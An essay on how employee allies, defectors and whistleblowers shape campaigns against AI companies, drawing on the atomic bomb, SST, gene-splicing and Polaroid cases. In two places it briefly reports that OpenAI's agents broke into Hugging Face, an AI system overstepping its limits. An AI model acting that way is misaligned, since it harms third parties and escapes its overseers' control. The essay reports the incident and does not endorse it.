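# Insider allies in campaigns against AI developers: what earlier technology campaigns and the protests of 2023 to 2026 show

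## What insider allies are and how they can affect a campaign

An insider ally is a current employee, manager or contracted expert of an organisation who shares at least part of the aim of a campaign against that organisation, and who acts on it. Disputes over dangerous technologies have produced such people for a long time. In July 1945 some of the scientists who had helped to build the atomic bomb petitioned the American president to hold back from using it. In July 2026 over a thousand staff members of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced AI systems, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). (An AI company, here, is one that develops the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.)

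In an outside campaign, people who do not work for the target organise to change what it does. The protesters who have gathered at the offices of AI companies since 2023 belong to such campaigns. Some of the companies' engineers may agree with them, so when protesters choose tactics, they have to weigh the pressure on management against the risk of driving those engineers away. The more insiders can do to halt or slow a technology, the more that loss matters.

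Sofia Liguori, an engineer at Google DeepMind, was an insider ally in February 2026, when she helped organise a demonstration outside the company's office against military uses of its AI. In October she resigned and explained her reasons to journalists, as HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* recounts. That made her a defector, a former insider who has left the organisation and speaks or works against its project. A whistleblower is an insider or former insider who discloses information about wrongdoing or danger without the organisation's consent. Daniel Ellsberg, the military analyst who gave the Pentagon's secret history of the Vietnam War to the press in 1971, is the familiar example. One person can hold several of these roles in turn, and many defectors never disclose a secret. *The Effect of Insider Versus Outsider Activism* (2025), citing earlier research, notes that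 whistleblowers tend to act alone, while employee activists often act in groups.

In *Why Do Some Social Movements Succeed While Others Fail?*, Bleoaja places insiders and outsiders on a single spectrum, according to how much they know about the target and how much they depend on it. Knowledge and dependence tend to rise together, because the job that gives an employee useful knowledge also provides their income. Most of the benefits and drawbacks of an alliance with insiders follow from this.

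### What an insider can give a campaign

Insider allies can first give a campaign information, because people can't oppose a project they have never heard of. Google employees circulated a letter against Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, after the secret project became public in August 2018. Insiders also know more ordinary things, such as which executive has doubts and when a decision is due. Bleoaja notes that employees who know their leaders' values can judge when to press and whom to approach. Contracts limit how much of this information reaches outsiders. Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter* reports that 13 current and former workers complained in June 2024 that confidentiality agreements blocked them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies themselves.

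An insider can also give a campaign credibility. A company can dismiss a protester as someone who does not understand the technology, but it is harder to dismiss a person who helped to build it. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, analyses AI researchers as an "epistemic community", a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about how their field works and a common policy aim. Drawing on earlier work, he expects such communities to persuade best when an issue is uncertain and prominent, when they can reach decision-makers, when respected data exist, when policy is at an early or technical stage, and when they are more united than their opponents. The last condition is hard to meet, since an AI company can usually find researchers of its own who disagree. An insider's expertise also has limits. Liguori worked on routing power through electrical grids, so her authority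 on military AI came mostly from having been an insider and having given up her job.

Insider allies can also have a say in internal decisions. An employee can object in the meeting where managers decide, before the company has announced anything and while it is still easy to change course. She may face a technology champion, a manager or scientist who promotes the new technology within the company. This kind of influence may be considerable, but it leaves little trace, and outsiders mostly have to take the insider's word for it.

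The threat to withhold scarce labour is easier to analyse. Belfield borrows a definition of bargaining power from labour economics, which holds that a side is strong if it can make a breakdown in talks damaging for its opponent while avoiding or withstanding the damage itself. When he wrote, AI researchers looked strong on both counts because companies struggled to replace them and they could move to similar jobs elsewhere. Estimates of the world's supply of AI specialists ranged from 22,400 to 300,000, largely reflecting how loosely people defined the category. In a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) likewise treats specialised skills and mobility as a source of collective power.

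The threat of staff leaving can influence a company before anyone leaves. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argued in November 2026 that AI companies fear their staff will conclude that they are "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire talent. But staff have this leverage only while trained people are scarce. Belfield expected the supply of trained people to grow, and left open whether demand would keep pace. AI systems also now do part of the work. 80,000 Hours reported the same month that Anthropic's AI was helping to build its successor twice as fast as a year earlier. If that continues, a walkout may harm a company less than it would have in 2020.

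A company can replace one engineer, so an insider's ability to recruit colleagues matters. *Cultivating dispersed collectivity* (Stoeber, 2024) summarises research showing that employees can mobilise their colleagues more effectively than outside activists can. Liguori, for example, became involved through a colleague. After Google fired American employees who had protested against its cloud contract with Israel, she wore a Palestine hoodie to the London office but, by her account, had no idea what to do next. A colleague who was leaving for ethical reasons put her in touch with a union drive and the campaign No Tech for Apartheid, and she stayed another year and organised.

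### What the alliance costs

The classic description of the costs comes from James Thomson, who worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968), he tried to explain why officials who doubted the war had so little effect on it.

Part of his answer was the "effectiveness" trap. An official concedes on one issue so that he will be heard on the next, then does the same again when the next one comes. He keeps his objections mild and doesn't resign, because resigning would end even his marginal chance of doing some good. Anyone who pursues the inside game, the strategy of seeking change through jobs, research and private persuasion within companies and governments, can reason the same way. A campaign that follows the lead of such people may soften its demands to what management could plausibly grant, such as a review board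 for a project it had set out to stop.

The alliance also depends on the company's goodwill, which the company can withdraw. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups investigating how OpenAI's agents had broken into the software company Hugging Face. He wrote that OpenAI had told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. OpenAI replied that all three had violated policies on sensitive information more than once, and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. KJZZ reports both accounts, and the public evidence does not settle which is right. Either way, the outside investigators lost their contact and had no say in the decision. Employees also depend on the company for money. In 2024 a Vox investigation found that OpenAI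 had made departing employees sign a non-disparagement agreement or risk losing shares they had already earned. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said he was embarrassed by the provision and that the company had removed it.

Finally, insider allies can hurt a campaign by helping a company look responsible. Thomson called the government's version of this the "domestication of dissenters". George Ball, the Undersecretary of State, became the in-house devil's advocate on Vietnam. He stated his objections from time to time, everyone felt that they had given the other side a full hearing, and the escalation continued. Doubters were also useful in public relations. One of Thomson's colleagues, also a doubter, spent three quarters of his working days on tasks such as soothing critics and receiving delegations of Quakers and clergymen, under orders to keep them away from the people who made policy.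 An AI company could use its safety researchers in much the same way. Thomson's essay is one participant's recollection, though, and he conceded that things might have got worse faster if Ball had kept quiet or left earlier.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

Social scientists have long asked whether a worried employee should stay, and most of their vocabulary comes from the economist Albert Hirschman. His *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970) considers what people do when a firm, organisation or state they belong to or buy from gets worse. They can leave (exit), or they can stay and try to change things by complaining, arguing or organising (voice). Loyalty, an attachment to the organisation, makes leaving harder and so delays it. Loyalty in this sense involves some calculation, because, as Zhang explains in a review of the book, the loyal member believes that the organisation's good decisions will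 outweigh its bad ones over time.

Voice also gives management clearer information than exit does. Lowenstein (2025) gives the example of a diner who says the hamburger is overcooked, which is a clear message even if the waitress ignores it. If the diner never comes back, the restaurant can only guess why. A person can also use voice repeatedly, but after leaving can no longer complain from within.

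An engineer at an AI company may pass protesters at the door each morning and agree with them that the company should stop building more powerful models. If she resigns quietly, the company may assume that a rival offered better pay, and it replaces her, perhaps with someone less worried. Her absence also weakens any argument going on inside the company. Hirschman warned that voice is "fatally weakened" when an organisation's most valuable members leave. If she stays and objects, her objections carry some weight because she can still threaten to resign, but she is exposed to everything Thomson described.

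She could also resign publicly. Hirschman observed that the hippies of the 1960s came closer to voice than earlier Americans who simply moved away, because they withdrew from society so spectacularly. A public resignation works similarly. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* reported that Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February 2026 and set out her objections to its advertising plans in *The New York Times*. Resigning this way communicates far more than leaving silently, but a person can do it only once per job.

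Loyalty may lead the engineer to stay and fight for change, or just to stay and wait. Hirschman thought that immigrants to the United States put off admitting any doubts about the country because they had given up a lot to get there. Something similar could well be true of someone who moved countries and competed hard for a job at an AI company, though this extends Hirschman's argument, which he did not test on employees.

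In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, a later article that shares the book's title, Hirschman (1980) argued that customers leave when a product tastes bad but speak up when it is a health hazard. An engineer who fears that AI will harm everyone cannot escape the harm by changing employer, so leaving solves less for her than for a customer who dislikes a product's taste. But everyone would benefit from a safer policy whether or not they had fought for it, which tempts each employee to let a colleague take the risk. Hirschman's answer was that people sometimes come to find taking part rewarding in itself. He had in mind the sudden wave of protest after the American invasion of Cambodia in 1970. If he is right, the number of employees who speak up may jump abruptly after a shock, and their silence beforehand is weak evidence that they are content.

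### What campaigns ask of employees, and how they treat them

A campaign can ask four things of a sympathetic employee, and they differ a good deal in what they cost her.

| Request | What the employee does | What the campaign gains | What the employee risks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Join | Takes part while keeping the job | Numbers and a route to colleagues | Discipline or dismissal |
| Speak | Objects in meetings, signs letters, talks to the press | Credibility and pressure on decisions | A stalled career or dismissal |
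| Leak | Passes on confidential material | Information | Dismissal, a lawsuit or prosecution |
| Quit | Leaves, silently or in public | A loss of labour for the company, and perhaps a witness | Income, shares and influence inside |

The requests can conflict. Employees who quit can no longer recruit colleagues at work, and a leak may lead management to exclude sympathetic staff from discussions where they could once give their views.

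Tactics also differ in how they treat employees, whom a campaign can roughly invite, ignore, shame or threaten. Wiblin, for example, invited Anthropic's staff to speak up against the company's draft federal AI bill. A campaign ignores employees when it lobbies legislators without ever mentioning the workforce. Shaming tells employees that they share the blame for what the company does. Like blockades and occupations, it is a confrontational tactic, meaning lawful or unlawful pressure that disrupts or publicly condemns the target. Threats and violence are a separate category because an employee who fears for her safety has little reason to consider whether the people threatening her are right. Threats and violence may also make the public see a movement's moderate groups more or less favorably, which researchers call a radical flank effect.

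Many campaigns mix these, inviting engineers while shaming executives. Anger seems to be a poor way to recruit employees. Katherine DeCelles, Scott Sonenshein and Brayden King found that sympathetic insiders were often as angry as outside activists, but their surveys did not show that the anger made insiders intend to act. In Kellogg Insight's *Why anger gets in the way of employee activism*, King says their findings contradict the assumption that whatever mobilises activists will also mobilise employees.

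Insiders and outsiders can also divide the work. *How Activists Collaboratively Divide the Labor of Making Change* (Buchter and Lobbedez, 2025) examines campaigns for LGBT rights in which groups took on persuasive or disruptive roles depending on their position inside or outside the organisation. It is unclear how far this applies to AI. A company can treat its LGBT employees fairly without changing what it sells, but an AI company that agreed to stop training new models would be giving up a central part of its business.

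### Outcomes and the problem of cause

A campaign can have one of four outcomes for the target's project: halted (the target ends it), delayed (it goes ahead later than planned), modified (it goes ahead in a changed form) or unchanged (it proceeds as before). These labels do not identify who or what caused the outcome. They also depend on whether "the project" means the target's part or the whole programme. In April 2018, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. That halted Google's part in the work, but the Pentagon could still hire another company.

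It is harder to establish that insiders changed a campaign's outcome than to classify them, partly because of when they speak. Miceli and Near (1985), in *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions*, surveyed nearly 8,600 employees of 15 organisations and found that those who had seen apparent wrongdoing were more likely to report it when it was serious and the evidence convincing. Serious, well-documented faults can also end a project without an insider's help. According to Ethical Systems' *Internal Reporting*, most employees complain internally first, and those who go to the press or the authorities do so after the organisation has punished or discouraged internal complaints. The project may therefore have been in trouble for months by the time a letter appears in the newspapers. Insiders may also find the courage to speak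 once a campaign looks likely to win, in which case the campaign's success brought them in.

The surviving records also underrepresent failures. An engineer who complained to her manager without result leaves no archive, and neither does a campaign that folded after two meetings. Belfield offered his cases as illustrations and included some well-known successes, so they can't be used to estimate a success rate. Wiblin's remark that the record of pressure on AI companies is "pretty remarkable" for the effort involved also needs caution, since he was arguing for more such pressure.

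Finally, several causes usually act at once. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* lists nine kinds of actor that can influence how an AI company governs itself, including workers, investors, competitors, the media and the public, and one could add accidents, costs and elections. On 12 September 2026 Altman said that OpenAI would give outside evaluators more access. In the two months before that, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, over a thousand AI company employees had signed their letter, and a researcher had resigned from Anthropic with dire public warnings. Anthropic had also just made a similar commitment. We cannot tell from the dates alone whether the staff letter mattered a great deal or hardly at all.

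Internal documents, when they become public, can show whether managers had decided to retreat before their employees objected. Comparing campaigns can also show that insider allies are not necessary, if a campaign won without any, or not sufficient, if one lost despite having many.

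## Scientists against the bomb, the supersonic airliner and gene splicing, 1945–1977

The scientists of the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb, had inside knowledge that would have been useful to a campaign against it, but the public did not know the project existed, so nobody could organise one. Scientists who objected could leave or complain to their superiors, and the government controlled who heard about it. In the later disputes over supersonic airliners and gene splicing, experts with inside knowledge could speak in public and work with people outside.

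### Leaving and petitioning in secret

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came from Britain to the project's laboratory at Los Alamos because he feared Germany would get the bomb first. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, said that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. By the end of that year it was clear that Germany had abandoned its own bomb project, and Rotblat asked to go home.

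Security officers responded with a thick dossier accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He refuted it easily, and the intelligence chief conceded that it was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. They agreed on the cover story that he was worried about his wife in Poland, and he sailed on Christmas Eve. In Hirschman's terms this was exit without voice, since his colleagues could not learn from his example. Holdren's *Retrospective* describes him as the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

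Rotblat later asked other scientists why they had stayed on the bomb project. Most often, they said they were curious to see whether the calculations would prove right. Some had expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed with him but feared for their careers. He thought most of the project's scientists had no moral scruples about the work. In the 1980s, opponents of missile defence signed a joint pledge to refuse money for it, so they were not isolated as he had been.

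Other doubters stayed and objected. In June 1945 a committee of seven at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck, wrote to the government about how it should first reveal the bomb. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that other countries could overcome America's lead within three or four years, so only an international agreement could keep American cities safe, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust such an agreement needed. It proposed demonstrating the bomb to United Nations representatives in a desert or on a barren island, and using it on Japan afterwards only if those nations and the American public approved. Even if an agreement was hopeless, the report argued, early use would start the arms race sooner, while waiting would let the United States extend its lead. Military censors inked out some sentences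 of the report.

The report came too late to shape the government's first decision. On 1 June, the Interim Committee, which advised the president on the bomb, concluded that the military should use it as soon as possible and without warning (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *The Franck Report*, 2017). Four senior physicists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, then considered the alternatives for the committee. As the Science Panel (1945), they advised telling Russia, France and China about the weapon before using it, but saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Belfield holds that experts persuade best when they are united, but the insiders with the best access already disagreed with the dissenters.

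Leo Szilard, a physicist in Chicago who had served on Franck's committee, tried to reach the president. In 1939 he had drafted the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that urged President Roosevelt to pursue atomic power. In the spring of 1945 he gave a memorandum to James Byrnes, who was about to become Secretary of State, but Byrnes refused to pass it on to President Truman. In July Szilard began circulating a petition. His first version opposed any use of the bomb, and he softened it after colleagues objected to the wording. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated 17 July, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Even then, it asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding.

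Seventy people in Chicago signed the petition, including Szilard. The microbiologist Howard Gest, who had signed at the project's site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, later searched the archives for the other signers. His *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb* counts about 152 signatures on three related petitions, 67 of them from Oak Ridge, where the text asked for a demonstration of the bomb first. More people might have signed, but the Army stopped the petition from circulating at Oak Ridge, and at Los Alamos Oppenheimer talked the physicist Edward Teller out of passing it round. Many employees did not know they were building a bomb, and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) points out that Groves's rule of telling workers only what their own job required also shrank the pool of possible signers.

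Szilard's colleagues pressed him to use official channels, and on 19 July he reluctantly gave the petition to Arthur Compton, one of the four physicists on the panel. Compton passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who sent it to Groves on 25 July. Groves's office delivered it to the office of Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, on 1 August, five days before the bombing of Hiroshima and while Truman was still abroad. Stimson's assistant put it in the secret file. An Army captain who kept the committee's records later explained in a memorandum that officials thought the proper authorities had already settled the question and that the scientists had had their chance to comment through the panel. Thomson later described officials using in-house doubters on Vietnam in much the same way.

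Nichols also misreported what the scientists thought. In a poll at Chicago, 15% chose whatever military use would bring surrender fastest, while 46% wanted a military demonstration in Japan, followed by another chance to surrender before full use. Nichols cited both groups as evidence that scientists supported the government's plans. A magazine later counted the same 46% among the 72% who wanted a demonstration, in Japan or the United States, before the bomb was used in combat. The magazine's reading fits the poll question better, but few respondents rejected the bomb outright.

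The bombing went ahead, but Groves's delays may not have mattered much. Ralph Bard, the Under Secretary of the Navy and a member of the Interim Committee, had the access that Szilard lacked, and he did not change the decision either. He disagreed with using the bomb without warning, and he met Truman and argued that the naval blockade had made an invasion unnecessary. Truman later told his aide Clark Clifford that he had considered a demonstration and decided that it would not be enough. Szilard had not expected to succeed. He wanted the scientists' objection on record, and the Army kept that record classified until 1958.

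Groves looked for evidence that would let him punish Szilard but found none. Few of the other signers continued in weapons work after the war. Some could not get security clearance, and others did not want to continue. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, found two official lists that sorted its signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often noted when their employment ended. He infers that officials used the lists for retaliation, which is plausible, but the lists alone do not prove it.

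### The scientists go public, 1945–46

The bombing of Hiroshima made the bomb's existence public, and within two months many of the same scientists were campaigning openly against the May-Johnson bill. The bill, introduced in October 1945, would have given control of atomic energy to a commission that military officers could dominate, and imposed prison terms for revealing atomic information. Garisto (2021), in *December 1945*, lists the scientists' aims as civilian control, fewer restrictions on research, and international control of atomic weapons.

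Scientists at the laboratories kept in touch by telegram and telephone, and by the end of the month the four main sites had agreed to send representatives to Washington to meet senators three times a week. The scientists founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, with a small office and one secretary. When the House committee allowed only one day of hearings, Szilard and others protested loudly enough to get a second. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, their supporters included the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and a large federation of trade unions. TIME's *The Atomic Age* reported that some scientists talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown.

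Their seniors again disagreed with them. Atomic Archive's *The May-Johnson Bill* records that Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, all members of the wartime panel, thought the bill acceptable, though Oppenheimer had misgivings. This time the dissenters did not need their seniors' approval to reach a politician. Truman withdrew his support for the bill by the end of November. In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement that put civilians in charge, and Truman signed it in August 1946 over Groves's objections.

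The government had changed its plan for running atomic energy but kept the bomb. Congress added a committee through which the military could advise the new civilian commission, and the president could order the commission to hand weapons to the armed forces. Efforts to establish international control, the aim closest to what Franck and Szilard had wanted, failed as relations with the Soviet Union worsened.

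FAS's *Our History* later described the Federation as "instrumental" in passing the law. The Federation probably was, but it had help. John Snyder, one of Truman's own officials, had written an analysis critical of the original bill, McMahon was an ambitious new senator looking for a cause, and many Americans disliked military control in peacetime. When the scientists succeeded in the winter after failing in July, the war was over and they were asking for much less, since a president could hand atomic energy to civilians and still have every weapon he wanted. Publicity alone therefore doesn't explain the different result.

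### The supersonic airliner

The campaign against the American supersonic transport (SST) sought to end the project. In 1963 President Kennedy committed the government to paying for an airliner that would fly at more than twice the speed of sound, and Boeing won the contract to design it. An aircraft at that speed produces a shock wave, which people on the ground hear as a sonic boom along its whole supersonic route, in a strip tens of miles wide. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which oversaw the project, subjected Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for five months. More than 15,000 people complained, and only 73% of those polled thought they could learn to live with booms of that strength.

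Most of what follows comes from *The Supersonic Transport* (2019), the online copy of a 1970s case history by supporters of the campaign's scientists. It credits much of the early opposition to William Shurcliff, a physicist who helped run a particle accelerator in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In March 1967 he and the Harvard biologist John Edsall founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom, which grew from nine members to about 4,000. Shurcliff worked on it most evenings and weekends. He sent press releases to some 200 newspapers, drew "bang zone" maps of the areas that would hear the booms regularly, and built his own machine for addressing newsletters. The league used publicity, advertisements and letters to Congress, and staged no blockades or occupations. Shurcliff had once worked for the government's wartime science office, but he had no inside knowledge of the supersonic airliner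 and relied on published information.

The government's own experts privately reached similar conclusions. Early in 1969 President Nixon ordered two reviews. A committee of officials received highly unfavourable reports on the aircraft from its working groups, and a panel of technical experts under the physicist Richard Garwin recommended ending the contracts. Nixon still went ahead with the aircraft and kept both sets of findings confidential. Congressman Henry Reuss got the officials' papers released that autumn, but they made almost no difference, since Congress approved the year's funding by the same lopsided margin as before. Garwin's report stayed secret until after the dispute was over.

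Most of the officials who had advised against the SST now kept quiet. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, had written in March 1969 that the government should not subsidise it. A year later he told Congress that he shared the president's faith in American industry to solve the remaining problems, and he described himself to one congressman as "a soldier". After losing the argument inside the government, he publicly supported the policy, much as Thomson's doubters had done.

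After DuBridge mentioned the secret report in public, congressional committees invited Garwin to testify, and he accepted. He became an insider ally without leaking the report. He described how the FAA had relaxed the contract each time Boeing missed a target. His best-known comparison was that one SST taking off would make as much noise as 50 jumbo jets. The SST's engines would reach 125 decibels on the scale used for aircraft noise, against a limit of 108 for new ordinary jets, and a difference of 17 decibels is roughly a fiftyfold difference in sound energy. He then wrote letters to newspapers, appeared on television and visited members of Congress.

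Two other people with government experience helped the campaign. Russell Train, chairman of the president's Council on Environmental Quality, testified while in office that a fleet of SSTs might damage the upper atmosphere, a fear that many had dismissed. Laurence Moss, an engineer who had lost faith in the aircraft during a fellowship at the Department of Transportation, brought the opposition groups together in the Coalition Against the SST. Shurcliff's league supplied much of the coalition's money. The coalition persuaded 15 economists, from Milton Friedman to John Kenneth Galbraith, to publish statements against the project.

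The House came within four votes of cutting off the project's funding in May 1970, the month in which Garwin and Train testified, and the Senate voted against the project that December. In March 1971 both houses voted to stop paying for the prototypes. The Harvard Crimson's *Senate Defeats SST* reported that the Senate vote was 51 to 46, despite pressure from the administration, industry and trade unions. Two months later the Senate rejected an attempt to revive the aircraft by 58 to 37. The government halted the American SST after spending nearly a billion dollars on it, while Britain and France went ahead with their rival aircraft, Concorde.

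Accounts differ on which argument defeated the supersonic transport (SST). Suisman, in *The Great Boomdoggle*, regards the sonic boom as the key to the campaign's victory. *The Supersonic Transport* gives more weight to money. It concludes that Congress withdrew its support mainly because it had other priorities, and that expert testimony about the aircraft's poor economics settled the matter. One episode favours the second explanation. About a week before the decisive vote, the Senate approved a bill to ban supersonic flights over the United States and hold the SST to the noise limits for ordinary jets. *Senate to vote on S.S.T* (The Press, 1971) described this as largely an effort to blunt the opposition. The senators still voted the aircraft down, so either noise was not their only objection or they did not trust the promised restrictions.

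The airliner's noise and its finances were hard to separate, though. Boeing's original design had moving wings whose machinery proved too heavy, and the replacement grew to 750,000 pounds, more than twice the weight in Kennedy's proposal. A heavier aircraft makes a louder boom. The FAA had based many of its sales forecasts on flights over land, so the market shrank with each city that refused to tolerate the boom. "We are all-out for economics now and to hell with the boom," an official told *The New York Times* in 1966. Shurcliff also weakened the financial case for the airliner by turning the public against the boom.

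Garwin's contribution is easier to see in individual votes than in the overall result. Peter Koff, an officer of Shurcliff's league, said that a 90-minute conversation with Garwin did more than anything else to turn Senator Thomas McIntyre of New Hampshire against the aircraft. Koff was on Garwin's side and may have exaggerated his influence. Still, the March vote would have gone the other way if three senators had switched, so a persuasive expert could matter. But Nixon had ignored the same advice when Garwin gave it privately in 1969. That advice began to matter once environmental groups had made the SST an election issue and senators needed respectable reasons to change their votes. A tight budget and disillusionment with government after Vietnam also helped. The campaign might have won without Garwin, but it seems much less likely that he could have stopped the aircraft alone.

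### Gene splicing: a pause by the practitioners

Researchers working on gene splicing, or recombinant DNA, asked for a pause themselves. In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists around the world to put off certain experiments until they understood the hazards. The experiments included giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and inserting genes from tumour viruses. No outside campaign had demanded a pause, and the letter had no legal force.

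Researchers seem to have complied with the pause. In February 1975 scientists from several countries met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules matched to its estimated danger, while the riskiest experiments should wait. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued similar guidelines in June 1976. The original pause lasted about seven months, from the letter to Asilomar, and restrictions continued after that. Gizmodo treats the letter as having remained in effect until the NIH guidelines, nearly two years after it appeared. The scientists had delayed some experiments and changed how laboratories did the rest.

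This was easier than stopping the SST because few laboratories could do the work, the scientists knew one another, and most of them depended on public grants. They were also asking each other only for a temporary pause, and nobody had to give up a product or a career.

The pause also left out whether the experiments should be done at all and who should decide, questions on which a biochemist had no special authority. The scientists had asked how to do the experiments safely, which was the part they were obviously expert in. In 1976 the Boston branch of Science for the People, an organisation of politically radical scientists, called for a national moratorium on all work that combined genes from organisms that do not naturally exchange them. The moratorium proposed in Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) would cover industrial and military laboratories as well as universities,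 and last until there were democratic procedures for deciding such matters. The group also wanted time to develop methods that did not create new microbes.

The NIH guidelines sorted experiments into four levels of containment, from P1 to P4, and Harvard's plan to build a P3 facility gave these critics something local to oppose. P3 meant controlled access and air pressure lower than in the surrounding rooms, so that air would flow in and not out. A local weekly ran an exposé on the dispute inside the university. According to Cambridge Day, members of Harvard's own biology faculty were among those who raised concerns. The critics found a willing listener in Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, who already loathed Harvard.

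Vellucci called a public hearing for 23 June 1976. He told the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", because most people in the room, himself included, did not understand scientists' abbreviations. The witnesses recorded in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1978) included Mark Ptashne, a Harvard biochemist who defended the research, and Ruth Hubbard, a Harvard biologist who opposed it. The councillors therefore had to judge between professors from the same university. Nine days after the hearing, Berg (1976) wrote to the council, citing his part in first raising the alarm and stressing the far-reaching benefits he expected from the research. His early warning made him a more credible defender of the work than someone who had never worried about it.

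Vellucci proposed a two-year moratorium on the riskier experiments. On 7 July the council voted 5 to 4 for one of three months, covering only P3 and P4 work, and set up a citizens' board, with no working research scientists on it, to study the hazards. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that the council later extended the pause by another three months. Science for the People welcomed the precedent but complained that Harvard's representatives had arranged the list of speakers on both sides, and that experiments at lower levels of containment continued at Harvard and MIT. Those experiments had fewer physical barriers, so they could be the greater risk if the guidelines had misjudged which experiments were dangerous.

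The citizens' board recommended letting the research proceed under extra local rules, and the council agreed in February 1977. Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that Vellucci's amendment to ban the research altogether failed. Vellucci then voted for the ordinance. The campaign had delayed some of Harvard's and MIT's work by about seven months and changed the conditions for it.

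The biologists who took their worries outside the university probably did more to cause the hearings than to decide the result. They gave the council a scientific dispute to investigate, and Vellucci's feud with Harvard helped turn it into a public fight. But the board accepted the basic approach that Berg's colleagues had worked out at Asilomar and made some additions. The hearings "paved the way" for Cambridge to become a world centre of biotechnology, according to GBH's *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026). Clear local rules may well have reassured companies, although Harvard and MIT would have attracted them in any case.

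## Employees who turned against Polaroid, nuclear power and missile defence, 1970–1990

None of the experts who spoke against the supersonic airliner worked for Boeing, so Boeing could not fire them. The people in the next three disputes had more to lose, because some worked for the company they criticised and others were scientists whom the government hoped to recruit for a programme.

### Polaroid and the South African passbooks

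In 1970 Caroline Hunter, a chemist at the camera company Polaroid in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Ken Williams, a company photographer, were on their way to lunch when they noticed an identity card on a bulletin board. It had a black colleague's photograph, an African name and the name of a South African mining department. The two then discovered that South Africa was using Polaroid equipment to make passbooks, according to Dissent's *When Polaroid Workers Fought Apartheid*. Under apartheid, a system of white rule and racial separation, black people had to carry these documents, and the police could detain anyone who failed to produce one. According to Polaroid's own figures, published in The Harvard Crimson's *100 Demonstrate Against Polaroid*, its equipment was used for 20% of the passbook photographs taken in 1970.

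Hunter and Williams formed the Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement with a few colleagues and put up fliers at work. Many employees did not believe that Polaroid did business in South Africa, so the two told them to ring the personnel department, which eventually took its phone off the hook. On 8 October the movement rallied near the company's headquarters and demanded that Polaroid leave South Africa completely, publicly state its position on apartheid, and give its South African profits to African liberation movements. Science for the People's *Actions at Polaroid* reprinted the demands.

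Two weeks later Polaroid made its first concession, agreeing to stop selling any product, including film, that the government might use in the passbook system. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Polaroid Stops Selling Its Film Products To South Africa* (1970), most of the 200 or so people at the rally were employees. Nobody had yet called a boycott, so the company seems to have acted mainly because its own staff had embarrassed it. But Polaroid was still selling other goods in South Africa, and on 27 October the movement and its outside allies called for a worldwide boycott until it left.

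A committee of 14 black and white Polaroid employees then sent four of its members to South Africa, and all four came back in favour of the company staying. In January 1971 Polaroid used full-page newspaper advertisements to announce a programme it called "An Experiment in South Africa". It promised to end sales to the government, to improve pay and training for the black employees of its South African distributor, Frank and Hirsch, and to spend some of its profits on black education. Brown (2013), in *The US Responds to Apartheid*, quotes Edwin Land, Polaroid's founder, worrying that if the company pulled out at once the newspapers would be full of the workers' movement.

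The committee gave management its own insiders. Like Hunter and Williams, the four travellers could say that they knew the company, and they could add that they had talked to black South Africans. Those South Africans could hardly have told them that Polaroid should withdraw, though, because South African law treated support for economic sanctions as terrorism. The programme also helped Polaroid with outsiders. When demonstrators asked the Harvard Cooperative Society, which ran campus shops, to stop selling Polaroid products, its directors refused because they thought the company was taking positive steps against apartheid.

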